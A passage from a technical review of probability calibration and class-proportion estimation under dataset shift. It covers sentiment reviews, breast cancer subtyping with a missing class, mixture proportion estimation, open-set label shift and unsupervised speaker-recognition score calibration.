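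| TransCal | Covariate shift | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.182 |
| PCC in bins | Covariate shift | 0.118 | 0.143 | 0.175 |
| DoC in bins | Either | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.173 |
| LaSCal | Label shift | 0.151 | 0.150 | 0.176 |
| EM | Label shift | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.481 |
| Bias-corrected EM | Label shift | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.228 |
| DMCal | Label shift | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.198 |

For two of the three sources, the two dedicated calibrators for covariate shift, TransCal and the method of Park and colleagues, were worse on average than Platt scaling, which uses no target data. TransCal did better than Platt scaling for models trained on Yelp, where the shift did the most damage. But PCC, which hardly changes the original scores, did just as well there, so TransCal's advantage may come from avoiding a harmful correction rather than from adapting to the new reviews. The comparison doesn't include an uncalibrated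 baseline, which would help to settle this.

DoC and PCC also had the best ECE, and their lead over the other methods was statistically significant. PCC did better than DoC when nearly all the reviews came from the new collection. Without labelled target reviews to simulate the shift, Moreo trained DoC on random samples of the source collection, so DoC could learn only how confidence relates to accuracy before the shift. Both of the best methods therefore made little use of the target data.

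The condition in *Expectation Consistency Loss* may explain this result. A confidence score keeps its meaning after a shift if the model is right just as often, on average, on the new mix of inputs that receive that score. This may have been roughly true when models moved from IMDb to Yelp. The comparison does not include that paper's method, which was published later.

The other two accuracy predictors, ATC and LEAP, had average Brier scores of 0.155 and 0.159 over all the reviews, compared with 0.145 for DoC and 0.146 for Platt scaling.

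### Results under label shift

The ranking was very different when only the class proportions changed. The table gives the squared version of ECE, averaged over the ten collections.

| Classifier | Platt scaling | LaSCal | EM | DMCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.91 | 2.22 | 1.04 | 1.23 |
| Neural network | 2.59 | 1.87 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.31 | 2.41 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
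| Naive Bayes | 9.53 | 2.47 | 6.28 | 6.64 |

For the first three classifiers, EM and DMCal had errors close to what chance alone could produce. The largest gains came where the source data were most unbalanced. In a collection with 2% positives, logistic regression had an error of 14.0 with Platt scaling and 1.0 with EM.

Naive Bayes, a simple classifier known for poorly calibrated scores, was the exception. On one collection it was right only 30% of the time, and both EM and DMCal had errors of about 35. LaSCal had an error of 11 on that collection and also did better on average than EM and DMCal over the other nine. DMCal can work with uncalibrated scores, but only if they separate the classes.

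By Brier score, DMCal had the best average rank of the 16 methods, 4.4, followed by bias-corrected EM at 4.6 and plain EM at 5.0. No other method ranked better than 7.8. LaSCal's average rank was 7.1 by ECE but 9.0 by Brier score, likely in part because a single temperature cannot move borderline cases from one class to the other when the class proportions change.

PacCal had the worst average rank by ECE. The accuracy predictors also calibrated poorly here, with DoC, LEAP and ATC averaging ranks of 9.8, 10.0 and 11.3, no better than Platt scaling at 9.8. LEAP was the best method for predicting the accuracy of whole samples under label shift, with DoC a close second, but this did not make their confidence scores accurate at each level within a sample.

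TransCal shows the same gap on the reviews. Averaging its calibrated scores gave the best estimates of the class proportions of any method, but TransCal was one of the worst at predicting accuracy, which requires separate calibration for predicted positives and predicted negatives. Moreo suggests that TransCal's scores are right on average but less informative about individual cases. The proportions were also easy to estimate, since always answering 50% would have been off by only about 2.5 percentage points.

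### Using a method under the wrong shift

On the reviews, LaSCal, DMCal and both versions of EM had worse average Brier scores than Platt scaling for every source collection. To see how this can happen, suppose in the two-output example that half the reviews in both collections are positive, but the new ones are harder to judge, so positives score "high" 60% of the time instead of 80%. Then 40% of the new reviews score "high". A label-shift method would estimate that the share of positives has fallen to 33%, and would change "high" from 80% to 67% and "low" from 20% to 11%. The correct values are 75% and 33%, so the method makes both scores less accurate.

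This can't be the whole explanation for EM's score of 0.481 on models trained on Rotten Tomatoes. With balanced classes, a forecast that is nearly certain of the same class every time scores about 0.5. The averages include test sets drawn mostly from the source collection, so EM must often have failed with hardly any shift. Miscalibration on the source data is the more likely cause, and bias-corrected temperature scaling did fix most of the problem. For example, it cut EM's Brier score from 0.442 to 0.143 for DistilBERT models moved to IMDb.

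Calibrating for the target data before running EM does not help, even with a method designed for the type of shift involved. Under label shift, EM after LaSCal was usually worse than EM alone. In the collection with 2% positives, applying LaSCal first raised the error for logistic regression from 1.0 to 23.8. Moreo attributes this to EM needing scores calibrated for the source data, which they no longer are once LaSCal has adjusted them for the new proportions.

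Using covariate-shift methods under label shift did less harm than the reverse. TransCal and the method of Park and colleagues still did better than Platt scaling on average, but much of the error remained. For logistic regression, TransCal's average error was 3.25, compared with 3.91 for Platt scaling and 1.04 for EM.

When Moreo used the methods to estimate class proportions, their ranking under one shift was nearly the reverse of their ranking under the other. DoC was an exception and did fairly well under both. But its training samples imitated changing class proportions only in the label-shift tests, so its training used some information about which shift was being tested. Moreo acknowledges that this may have given it an advantage.

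One experiment uses text and language models and the other uses tables and simpler classifiers, so some differences in the rankings could come from the data rather than the kind of shift. Reviews can also be used to study label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses reviews of books and electronics and varies the share of positive ones in both the training and the test data.

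Moreo concludes that developers need to be fairly sure which type of shift they face, and calls for better ways to detect it. The performance of a single method is weak evidence of which type has occurred. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* therefore tests covariate shift and label shift as separate hypotheses, and does not infer from one weighting method's failure that the probability of the label given the input has changed.

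## Breast cancer subtyping: when a class is missing or new in the target data

So far, the source and target data have had the same classes. In medicine they may not, because research groups define diseases differently and new diseases appear. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2026) tests a classifier with six tumour classes on patients whose official labels come from a five-class scheme.

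Doctors can group breast tumours into molecular subtypes by gene activity, and the subtype can affect treatment. A standard called PAM50 has five subtypes: Luminal A, Luminal B, HER2-enriched, basal-like and normal-like. METABRIC, a large patient dataset, adds a sixth, claudin-low.

The researchers trained a logistic regression on the activity of 412 genes in 958 METABRIC patients, 9.5% of whom had claudin-low tumours. They applied it to two cohorts with PAM50 labels, 987 patients from TCGA-BRCA and 266 from GSE21653. They converted the measurements to ranks within each cohort so that data from different equipment would be comparable. GSE21653 covers only 369 of the genes, so they refitted the classifier for that cohort.

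### Removing the missing class

The classifier called 75 of the TCGA-BRCA tumours claudin-low, and all 75 count as errors because PAM50 has no such class. They included 44% of the normal-like tumours and 22% of the basal-like ones. Overall accuracy was 73.8%, the same as on held-out METABRIC patients, so the problem could not be detected from overall accuracy alone.

The correction first sets the probability of claudin-low to zero and rescales the others. For example, a prediction of 50% basal-like, 30% claudin-low and 20% normal-like becomes 71% basal-like and 29% normal-like. This is the correction formula for known class proportions, with the claudin-low share set to zero and the other classes kept in their old ratio. The correction then uses EM to estimate the proportions of the remaining five classes. Neither step uses target labels, since the list of allowed classes comes from the PAM50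 standard.

The researchers also retrained the classifier with five classes, either leaving out the claudin-low patients or relabelling them as basal-like. The Brier scores below sum the squared errors over all classes.

| Method | TCGA-BRCA: accuracy | Brier | ECE | GSE21653: accuracy | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.8% | 0.376 | 0.035 | 63.2% | 0.492 | 0.084 |
| Claudin-low removed | 79.7% | 0.291 | 0.056 | 68.4% | 0.427 | 0.036 |
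| Claudin-low removed, then EM | 80.7% | 0.275 | 0.046 | 74.1% | 0.378 | 0.060 |
| Retrained without claudin-low patients | 80.0% | 0.289 | 0.056 | 69.6% | 0.403 | 0.047 |
| Retrained with them as basal-like | 76.9% | 0.328 | 0.034 | 72.2% | 0.375 | 0.048 |

Both steps improved the Brier score in both cohorts. On TCGA-BRCA, most of the gain came from removing the claudin-low class. EM added more on GSE21653, where basal-like tumours are more common than in METABRIC.

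The full correction, however, raised ECE on TCGA-BRCA. It lowered ECE on GSE21653, where removing claudin-low without EM gave the lowest value. Small samples may explain much of this, since a perfectly calibrated classifier could have an ECE of around 0.03 on 987 patients and 0.05 on 266 by chance. The Brier score is the better measure here, though part of its improvement comes from more accurate predictions rather than better calibration.

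### Looking for the missing class in the data

The researchers also ran EM on all six classes, without excluding claudin-low. It estimated that 7.5% of patients in TCGA-BRCA and 7.2% in GSE21653 were claudin-low, although no patient in either cohort has that label. On TCGA-BRCA, accuracy rose only to 76.0%, compared with 80.7% when EM used the correct list of classes.

They then tried to detect missing classes automatically. One detector compared the total probability given to each class with the amount expected from the source data. Another fitted a mixture of normal distributions for every possible set of four, five or six subtypes, then chose the set with the best fit after a penalty for complexity. It wrongly reported at least one missing class in 27 of 30 simulated cohorts that had no missing class.

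In a larger simulation, the best of six detectors was a simple rule based on EM's estimated class proportions. It identified exactly the right set of missing classes in 55% of 720 simulated cohorts. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed detections and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect detection, was 0.995 when classes were missing but nothing else had shifted. The score fell to 0.543 when there was also strong covariate shift and the proportions of the other classes had changed.

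A missing class can therefore sometimes be detected. Under label shift, if the matrix equation has only one solution, the missing class's share in that solution is zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should take the list of classes from a cohort's documentation, because none of their detectors was reliable when the data had also shifted in other ways. They do not claim to have proved that detection is impossible.

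Claudin-low was also a mild case. In the simulations, an uncorrected classifier lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy when claudin-low was removed from the target, compared with 11.3 when Luminal A, the most common subtype, was removed. When Luminal B tumours were recorded as Luminal A, correcting for this would have raised accuracy by 12 points from 79%, a level that might already look acceptable.

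### Why the data fit more than one explanation

TCGA-BRCA may well contain tumours that would be labelled claudin-low in METABRIC. PAM50 has no claudin-low class, so these tumours receive another subtype's label. Suppose 7.5% of the tumours in one cohort are labelled claudin-low, and a second cohort has the same tumours labelled basal-like or normal-like. The gene measurements are identical, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cohorts.

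In the second cohort, the basal-like and normal-like classes have different distributions than in METABRIC, and one cannot assume that all the claudin-low tumours became basal-like. Retraining on that assumption gave the best Brier score of any method on GSE21653, but on TCGA-BRCA it did much worse than leaving out the claudin-low patients.

The simplest version of this problem is a mixture of one known and one unknown distribution. It also arises when researchers have labelled examples of only one class. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (Jain et al., 2016) gives the example of estimating how many of a species' proteins are enzymes. Experiments can confirm that a protein is an enzyme, but a failed experiment does not prove that it isn't.

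Suppose the old classes together put 80% of their scores in the first bin and 20% in the second. In the target data, the bins contain 56% and 44%. The target may be 70% old material plus a new class that lies entirely in the second bin:

0.7 × (80%, 20%) + 0.3 × (0%, 100%) = (56%, 44%).

It may also be 50% old material plus a new class split 32% to 68%:

0.5 × (80%, 20%) + 0.5 × (32%, 68%) = (56%, 44%).

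Old shares of 70% and 50% both fit the data exactly, and so does any other old share below 70%. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the general argument. Starting from any solution, one can count some of the old material as part of the new class instead, and the result still fits the data because the total is unchanged. Moving 20 percentage points of old material turns the 70% solution into the 50% one.

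The choice also affects confidence scores. The probability that a case belongs to the old classes is those classes' share of the target data, multiplied by the fraction of old-class cases that fall in its bin, and divided by the fraction of all target cases that fall in that bin.

| Old share | New class: first bin, second bin | Chance of being old in first bin | In second bin |
|---|---|---|---|
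| 70% | 0%, 100% | 100% | 32% |
| 50% | 32%, 68% | 71% | 23% |
| 20% | 50%, 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 0% | 56%, 44% | 0% | 0% |

### Irreducibility and the largest old share

The old share cannot exceed 70%, because at 70% old material already accounts for every score in the first bin. In general, the largest possible old share is the smallest ratio of target frequency to old frequency across the bins. Here the ratios are 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.7 and 0.44 / 0.20 = 2.2, so the limit is 70%.

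The answer becomes unique if the new class contains no hidden share of the old one. This condition is called irreducibility and comes from a 2010 paper by Blanchard, Lee and Scott. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, state it formally. The new distribution G is irreducible with respect to the old distribution H if one cannot write

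G = γ × H + (1 − γ) × F

for any distribution F and any γ above zero. The new class split 32% to 68% fails this test, because it is itself 40% old material and 60% material from the second bin. The class that lies entirely in the second bin passes. Under irreducibility, the old share must therefore be 70%.

The condition holds if old cases occur somewhere that new cases never do. It can also hold when the two classes overlap everywhere. Sanderson and Scott give the example of two normal distributions with different means, where the old one is at least as spread out as the new one. If the new one is more spread out, the condition fails.

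Jain and colleagues propose always describing the mixture with the largest possible old share, which they call the max-canonical form. This makes the answer unique, and they prove that the form can still represent every mixture that the unrestricted model can. The data can therefore never show that the choice was wrong.

If irreducibility fails, the largest share is too high. When the true old share is a and the new class contains a hidden old share g, the method returns

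a + (1 − a) × g.

In the example with 50% old material, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%. The error is small if the new class contains little old material.

Jain and colleagues' algorithm, AlphaMax, finds the largest possible old share by fixing the share at a series of values and measuring how well the model can fit the data at each. The fit should be equally good up to the largest possible share and then get worse, so the algorithm finds the point where it starts to get worse. For complex inputs, AlphaMax first trains a classifier to distinguish the known examples from the unlabelled ones, then replaces each input with the classifier's output, a single score. They prove that this step does not change the proportions.

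Even with irreducibility, estimating the share can require a lot of data. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that, in the worst case, any estimator converges arbitrarily slowly. One reason is that the smallest ratio may occur where there are hardly any cases. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives a weaker condition that still determines the share. It also gives a way to remove the bias of existing methods when this condition holds but irreducibility does not.

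### What a researcher can claim

If irreducibility holds, 70% is an estimate of the share of target cases that belong to the old subtypes. Otherwise, it is only an upper bound, so at least 30% of target cases are new. With 1,000 target cases and a precisely known old distribution, sampling error raises the 95% upper limit on the old share to about 73%.

The same applies to individual scores. Without the condition, a case in the second bin has at most a 32% chance of being old, so it is probably new whichever solution is true. That may be enough to justify sending such cases to an expert. For the first bin, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative, but with the condition, every case in that bin is old.

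Justifying the irreducibility assumption requires information from outside the data, such as knowledge of the disease. The subtyping study also used outside information, but that information was more certain because the PAM50 standard defines the possible labels.

### Several known classes and one new one

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) extends the problem to several known classes and one new class, as when COVID-19 arrived while a diagnostic system was in use. In open-set label shift, the label shift assumption holds for the known classes, but nothing is known in advance about the new class's share or distribution.

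They prove that a unique answer generally requires a set of inputs where the new class never occurs and where the matrix equation can separate the known classes. The existence of such a set does not guarantee a unique answer, because nobody knows which inputs it contains. In one of their examples, with two known classes and five possible inputs, the known classes could make up 30% and 30% of the target, leaving 40% for the new class, or 19% and 50%, leaving 31%. Each solution has its own set of inputs without the new class, and both reproduce the target data.

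Either of two stronger conditions makes the answer unique:

- **Strong positivity:** each known class has some inputs that belong to it alone. Sanderson and Scott make a similar assumption and illustrate it with handwritten digits, where a very clear 7 could not be any other digit.
- **Separability:** the new class never overlaps with any known class, and the known classes' distributions are linearly independent. The known classes can overlap with each other.

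Under strong positivity, one can estimate each known class's share separately by treating everything else as the unknown distribution. Suppose 40% of source cat photographs and 8% of all target photographs score above 95% for "cat". If only cats score that high, cats make up 8 / 40, or 20%, of the target. Subtracting all the known shares from 100% gives the new class's share. However, the estimates for known classes tend to be slightly too high, and the errors add up. With 20 known classes, overestimating each share by one percentage point would make the new class's share 20 points too low.

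Garg and colleagues avoid this with PULSE, which uses the separate estimates only to find the proportions of the known classes relative to each other. It then reweights the source data to match and treats all the known classes as a single old distribution, so it estimates only one old share. To get the final probability of a known class, PULSE multiplies the probability that the case is old by the source classifier's probability for that class, corrected for label shift.

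PULSE was tested on seven datasets by hiding some classes from the source data and merging them into one new class. The table shows four of the datasets. BreakHis contains microscope images of breast tumours.

| Dataset | Accuracy: source classifier | Separate estimates | PULSE | Error in new share: separate estimates | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 83.6% | 86.1% | 3.6 points | 0.8 points |
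| CIFAR-100 | 46.6% | 36.3% | 63.4% | 29.8 points | 7.8 points |
| Newsgroups | 39.3% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 37.3 points | 6.1 points |
| BreakHis | 70.0% | 75.6% | 79.1% | 5.9 points | 5.4 points |

PULSE had the highest accuracy on all seven datasets. It also estimated the new class's share best on all but CIFAR-100, where a simple classifier trained to tell source from target images had an error of 4.6 points. The experiments measured accuracy and class shares, not whether the final probabilities were calibrated. They also held the known classes' distributions fixed.

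Another approach allows the new class to overlap with the known ones but restricts its shape. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, assume that each class's density equals that of a reference class multiplied by

exp(α + β × φ(x)),

where φ(x) is a list of features chosen in advance, and α and β differ between classes. The reference density can have any shape. They prove that the class shares are then unique under mild conditions, and fit the model with a version of EM that also estimates α and β for the new class. The inputs must be detailed enough for the formula to rule something out. In the two-bin example, it would not help, because any new class with cases in both bins fits the formula.

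In simulations with overlapping normal distributions, the method's estimate of the new class's share was typically off by 4 percentage points, compared with 10 for PULSE. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true shares about 95% of the time.

The team then tested the method on mobile phones in four price ranges, with the most expensive range missing from the source data. That range made up 40% of the target data, and the method estimated 41.4%, with a 95% interval of 38.7% to 44.2%. PULSE was similarly close, at 38.8%, but it estimated the share of one known class at 36.8% when the true share was 20%. The new method's advantage depends on the assumed formula being roughly right, which cannot be checked directly for a class with no labelled examples.

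All these methods require the known classes to keep their distributions. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, prove that if those distributions can change too, strong positivity is no longer enough. Any algorithm will have an expected error rate of at least 50% in some cases that satisfy strong positivity, even though a perfect classifier exists.

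CoLOR can find a new class even if the known classes have changed, provided that the new class is completely separable from the known ones and every kind of known case in the target also occurs in the source data. It did better than earlier methods on images and product reviews, especially when the new class was small. Complete separability would be hard to defend for breast cancer subtypes, though. Even on METABRIC's own test patients, a classifier that also used clinical and DNA methylation data missed 8 of the 19 claudin-low tumours.

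## Speaker recognition: fitting both score distributions without labels

Most of the methods so far use labelled source data to learn how the model scores each class. What they learn no longer applies if the scores for every class change in the target data, which often happens in speaker recognition. A speaker recogniser compares two recordings and outputs a score that tends to be higher if the same person speaks in both. A new language, microphone or noise level can change the scores of both same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, so the label shift assumption does not hold.

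For example, suppose same-speaker pairs score 4 on average, different-speaker pairs score 0, and half of all pairs are same-speaker. On a noisier telephone line, every score falls by 1, so the overall average falls from 2 to 1. The adjusted count based on average scores would estimate that 25% of pairs are same-speaker, although the share is still 50%.

*Generative Modelling for Unsupervised Score Calibration* (Brümmer and Garcia-Romero, 2013) assumes that scores for same-speaker pairs and scores for different-speaker pairs each follow a normal distribution. It then estimates both distributions and the share of same-speaker pairs from unlabelled scores alone.

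### From a score to a likelihood ratio

The method outputs a log-likelihood ratio instead of a probability. This is the logarithm of how much more common a score is among same-speaker pairs than among different-speaker pairs. It doesn't depend on the proportion of same-speaker pairs, so users can add the prior log-odds for their own situation to get the log-odds that a particular pair is same-speaker.

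Write μ₁ and μ₂ for the average scores of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, and σ for the standard deviation, which the model assumes is the same in both classes. A score s then has the log-likelihood ratio

s × (μ₁ − μ₂) / σ² + (μ₂² − μ₁²) / (2σ²).

With averages of 4 and 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the log-likelihood ratio is s − 2. A score of 3 gives a log-likelihood ratio of 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If half of all pairs are same-speaker, the probability that this pair is same-speaker is 73%, but if only 1% are, it is 2.7%. On the noisier line, the correct formula is s − 1, so the old formula gives log-likelihood ratios that are 1 too low.

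The shared standard deviation makes the formula a straight line, and it also follows from the definition of calibration. A calibrated log-likelihood ratio of x must be eˣ times as common among same-speaker pairs as among different-speaker pairs. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) defines perfect calibration by this property. The property implies that if the calibrated log-likelihood ratios of different-speaker pairs are normally distributed, those of same-speaker pairs are too, with the same variance.

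### Fitting the mixture with EM

The unlabelled scores come from a mixture of the two distributions:

P(s) = π × N(s; μ₁, σ²) + (1 − π) × N(s; μ₂, σ²),

where π is the share of same-speaker pairs and N is the normal density. With the retinal images, EM estimated only the class proportions, because the source data supplied the rest. Here it has to estimate all four numbers. Each round has two steps:

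1. Use the current four numbers to compute the probability that each pair is same-speaker.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels and recompute the four numbers from them.

For example, four pairs might score −3, −1, 1 and 5. EM starts from guesses of 4 for the same-speaker mean, 0 for the different-speaker mean, 2 for the standard deviation of both groups and 50% for the share of same-speaker pairs. These guesses give the four pairs same-speaker probabilities of 0.7%, 4.7%, 26.9% and 95.3%, which average to a new share of 32%. EM then uses the probabilities to weight the scores, so the pair that scored 1 has a weight of 0.27 in the same-speaker mean and 0.73 in the different-speaker mean. The new means are 3.9 and −1.1, and the standard deviation falls to 1.8. EM repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

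### Why the answer is unique

By a standard result, a mixture of two normal distributions with the same variance determines both means, the variance and each component's share, up to swapping the two components. This requires the means to differ and both classes to be present.

Both score distributions can be recovered without labels because nearly all scores at the far right of the mixture come from the component with the higher mean. The logarithm of a normal density is a parabola, so the logarithm of the mixture's density is close to a parabola there. Its three coefficients determine the component's mean, variance and share. Subtracting this component from the mixture leaves the other one.

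The two components can still be swapped, because the scores alone don't show which one contains the same-speaker pairs. If 30% of pairs score around 3 and 70% around −1, the mixture fits equally well whichever group we label same-speaker, but swapping the labels reverses the sign of every log-likelihood ratio. Brümmer and Garcia-Romero resolve this by requiring same-speaker pairs to score higher on average, which holds for any recogniser that works better than chance.

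Other applications may need labels for this step. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) fits two hidden states to signals from a language model's reasoning. It treats as reliable the state that occurs more often with correct final answers in calibration data. The paper warns that EM does not guarantee that the two states match correct and incorrect reasoning steps.

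### Skewed scores and overlapping classes

Without labels, the method relies on the assumption that each class's scores are normally distributed, so the result can be badly wrong if the real scores have a different shape. The assumption is especially risky when one class is rare. In one of Brümmer and Garcia-Romero's datasets, only 0.07% of pairs are same-speaker. About the same share of a normal distribution lies more than 3.2 standard deviations above its mean. If twice as many different-speaker pairs scored that high as a normal distribution predicts, the excess would be about as large as the entire same-speaker class, and EM could easily fit the same-speaker distribution to the excess instead.

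Heavy overlap makes the fit unreliable even if both distributions are normal. Suppose the two classes are equally common. If their means are four standard deviations apart, roughly as in Brümmer and Garcia-Romero's data, the histogram has two clear peaks. Halfway between them, the density is 70% lower than that of a single normal distribution with the same overall mean and variance. If the means are only one standard deviation apart, the density there is just 1.3% lower, so a great many scores are needed to detect that there are two classes. The fitted shares and means are then very uncertain, and a slight departure from normality can change them greatly.

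### How precise the estimates are

Brümmer and Garcia-Romero did not expect unlabelled scores to be this informative, so they studied the likelihood before relying on EM. They computed it for many combinations of the same-speaker share and the distance between the means, each time setting the other parameters to the values that maximized it.

Swapping the components always produces two identical peaks in the likelihood, and the rule about average scores removes one of them. Even with that rule, the likelihood still had two peaks at different values of the share. EM climbs to a nearby peak, so a bad starting point can lead it to the wrong one.

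These two peaks looked about equally high on a logarithmic scale, but only one sharp peak remained on the ordinary scale. A difference of 20 in the log-likelihood is tiny in a sum over millions of scores, yet it makes one peak almost 500 million times as high as the other.

To measure how sharp the posterior was, they used the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a normal distribution centred on its peak. The curvature of the log-posterior at the peak determines the spread. With a single parameter, if moving 0.02 from the peak lowers the log-posterior by one half, the standard deviation is 0.02. With four parameters, inverting the negative of the matrix of second derivatives gives the variances and covariances.

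The resulting errors were very small. With 42 million scores, the standard deviation was 0.023 for the estimated same-speaker mean and 0.0004 for the estimated different-speaker mean. The estimated share of same-speaker pairs was uncertain by 0.7% of its value.

A fully Bayesian method would average the probability of a new score over all plausible sets of parameters, separately for each class, and then take the ratio. Averaging can bend the straight line from scores to log-likelihood ratios, mainly when there are few calibration scores or the new score is far from all of them. With millions of scores and such a sharp peak, averaging made no practical difference, so Brümmer and Garcia-Romero used only the best-fitting parameters.

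These error estimates cover only sampling error and assume that the model is right. In the dataset of 42 million scores, the unlabelled fit gave a same-speaker mean of 9.9 and the labels gave 8.2, a difference of about 75 times the estimated standard deviation. The difference also affects decisions. At even prior odds, a score of 2 means a 50% chance of the same speaker with the unlabelled fit and about 80% with the labelled one.

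### Results on telephone and microphone speech

The first dataset had about 7 million calibration scores from telephone speech, 4% of them from same-speaker pairs, and about 400,000 test scores from a later collection. The second mixed telephone and microphone recordings of different lengths and noise levels, and had 42 million calibration scores and 9 million test scores.

Brümmer and Garcia-Romero measured the error rate of decisions made by trusting the log-likelihood ratios. They divided it by the error rate of always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is lower, so a value of 1 means the recogniser is no help. Each column is for a different assumed share of same-speaker pairs in use.

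| Data and calibration | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million scores, labels from older recordings | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 7 million scores, with labels | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 7 million scores, without labels | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 7 million scores, best possible threshold | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 42 million scores, with labels | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
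| 42 million scores, without labels | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 42 million scores, best possible threshold | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

On the first dataset, calibrating without labels worked much better than calibrating with labels from recordings at least a decade older. It also did better than calibrating with labels from the same data in three of the four columns. At even odds, it matched the best possible threshold, with an actual error rate of about 5.5%.

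On the second dataset, calibration without labels was nearly as good as labelled calibration when same-speaker pairs were rare, but clearly worse when same-speaker and different-speaker pairs were equally likely. Brümmer, Swart and van Leeuwen (2014), in *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition*, suggest a reason. Using the same 42 million scores with their labels, they found that a straight line could calibrate well only over part of the range. Developers with labels can choose that part by giving one class more weight in the fit. Without labels, each score counts equally, so the very common different-speaker pairs dominate the fit, and the line works best where same-speaker pairs are rare.

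### Removing the same-speaker pairs

To see how rare same-speaker pairs could be, Brümmer and Garcia-Romero removed every pair labelled as same-speaker from the calibration scores. The normalised error at even odds stayed about the same, at 0.12 on the first dataset and 0.10 on the second, although the method should have failed with one class missing.

They suggest that labelling errors may explain this. Some participants had registered more than once under different identification numbers, so the labels treated them as different people and some real same-speaker pairs remained. The fitted shares imply about 95 such pairs in the first dataset and about 2,100 in the second. The same errors could explain why the method beat labelled calibration on the first dataset, since the labelled fit would have counted these pairs as different-speaker pairs.

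The experiment doesn't prove this explanation. If a few different-speaker pairs had unusually high scores, EM could have fitted its second component to them and still produced a reasonable line by luck. Brümmer and Garcia-Romero advise against applying the method blindly to other data.

### Later tests with other distributions

In their 2014 comparison, Brümmer and colleagues also fitted other distributions to the labelled scores. Student's t-distribution can have heavier tails than a normal distribution, but is symmetric. It did worse than normal distributions with separate variances, probably because it made both tails heavier to account for a skew. The normal-inverse-Gaussian (NIG) distribution, which has separate parameters for skewness and tail weight, did best. Brümmer and colleagues left the unlabelled case for later work.

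*On the Distribution of Speaker Verification Scores* (Cumani, 2021) shows that scores from PLDA, a common type of recogniser, are not normally distributed even in theory. PLDA represents each recording as a list of numbers, each the sum of the speaker's typical value and random variation. Even if both parts are normally distributed, the log-likelihood ratio is not, because it depends on squares of these numbers. Different-speaker scores have a long left tail, while same-speaker scores are symmetric but have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

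Cumani therefore proposes variance-gamma distributions, which can have this shape. He requires the two classes to satisfy the eˣ property after a straight-line correction, which ties their parameters together. The model then has five parameters, not counting the share of same-speaker pairs, compared with three for the normal model and eight for two separate NIG distributions.

He tested the models on data from three evaluations run by NIST, the US standards institute. In the results below, 0.5% of the calibration pairs are same-speaker. The measure is Cllr, a penalty for misleading log-likelihood ratios. Lower is better, and a recogniser that gives no information scores 1.

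| Evaluation and recogniser | Logistic regression with labels | Normal | Separate NIG | Tied variance-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, PLDA | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.715 | 0.108 |
| 2012, support vector machine | 0.061 | 0.080 | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| 2019, PLDA | 0.245 | above 1 | 0.414 | 0.289 |
| 2019, support vector machine | 0.165 | above 1 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

Brümmer and Garcia-Romero's normal model worked well on the 2010 data by this measure, but on the 2019 data it was worse than having no recogniser. Cumani started EM from values fitted with labels, so a bad starting point cannot explain the failure. The different-speaker scores had a heavier left tail than right tail, and a normal distribution cannot fit both. The model overestimated the number of high scores from different-speaker pairs, so it assigned the real same-speaker scores to that class.

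Two separate NIG distributions were instead too flexible. They fit the scores very closely when labels were available, but without labels they let EM assign many different-speaker scores to the same-speaker class.

The tied variance-gamma model came close to calibration with labels in most tests, even when only 0.05% of the 2019 calibration pairs were same-speaker. On the 2010 data, the normal model had a slightly lower (better) Cllr than variance-gamma, but its error on the evaluation's official measure, which emphasises false acceptances, was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for variance-gamma.

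The starting point for EM still mattered for some models. *Normal Variance-Mean Mixtures for Unsupervised Score Calibration* (Cumani, 2019) had earlier proposed asymmetric distributions for this task, including a tied version of the NIG model. In one of the 2021 tests, with 0.05% same-speaker pairs, the tied NIG model had a Cllr of 0.22 when EM started from labelled estimates and above 1 when it did not. The variance-gamma model had a Cllr of about 0.24 in both cases.

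All these tests used calibration data similar to the test data, and the new models still assume a straight line can correct the scores. Cumani and Sarni (2023), in *The Distributions of Uncalibrated Speaker Verification Scores*, show that a new environment can also change the shape of the distributions, in which case a straight line may not be enough. Under their model, same-speaker scores skew to the right if the new speakers are easier to tell apart than those in the training data, and to the left if they are harder.

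### Creating labels from unlabelled recordings

Labelled calibration is still in use. For example, *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) fits a logistic regression to pairs from the training set, using the length and noise level of each recording as well as the score. Developers without labels for a new environment can try to create some.

*Unsupervised Score Calibration for Speaker Verification Systems* (Profant and Matějka, 2018) cuts each recording in half. The two halves form a same-speaker pair, and the paper treats halves of different recordings as different-speaker pairs. It then fits the same model of two normal distributions with a common variance. This lowered Cllr from 3.40 to 0.81. The remaining error was large because two halves of one call are unusually easy to match, and some pairs from different calls had the same speaker.

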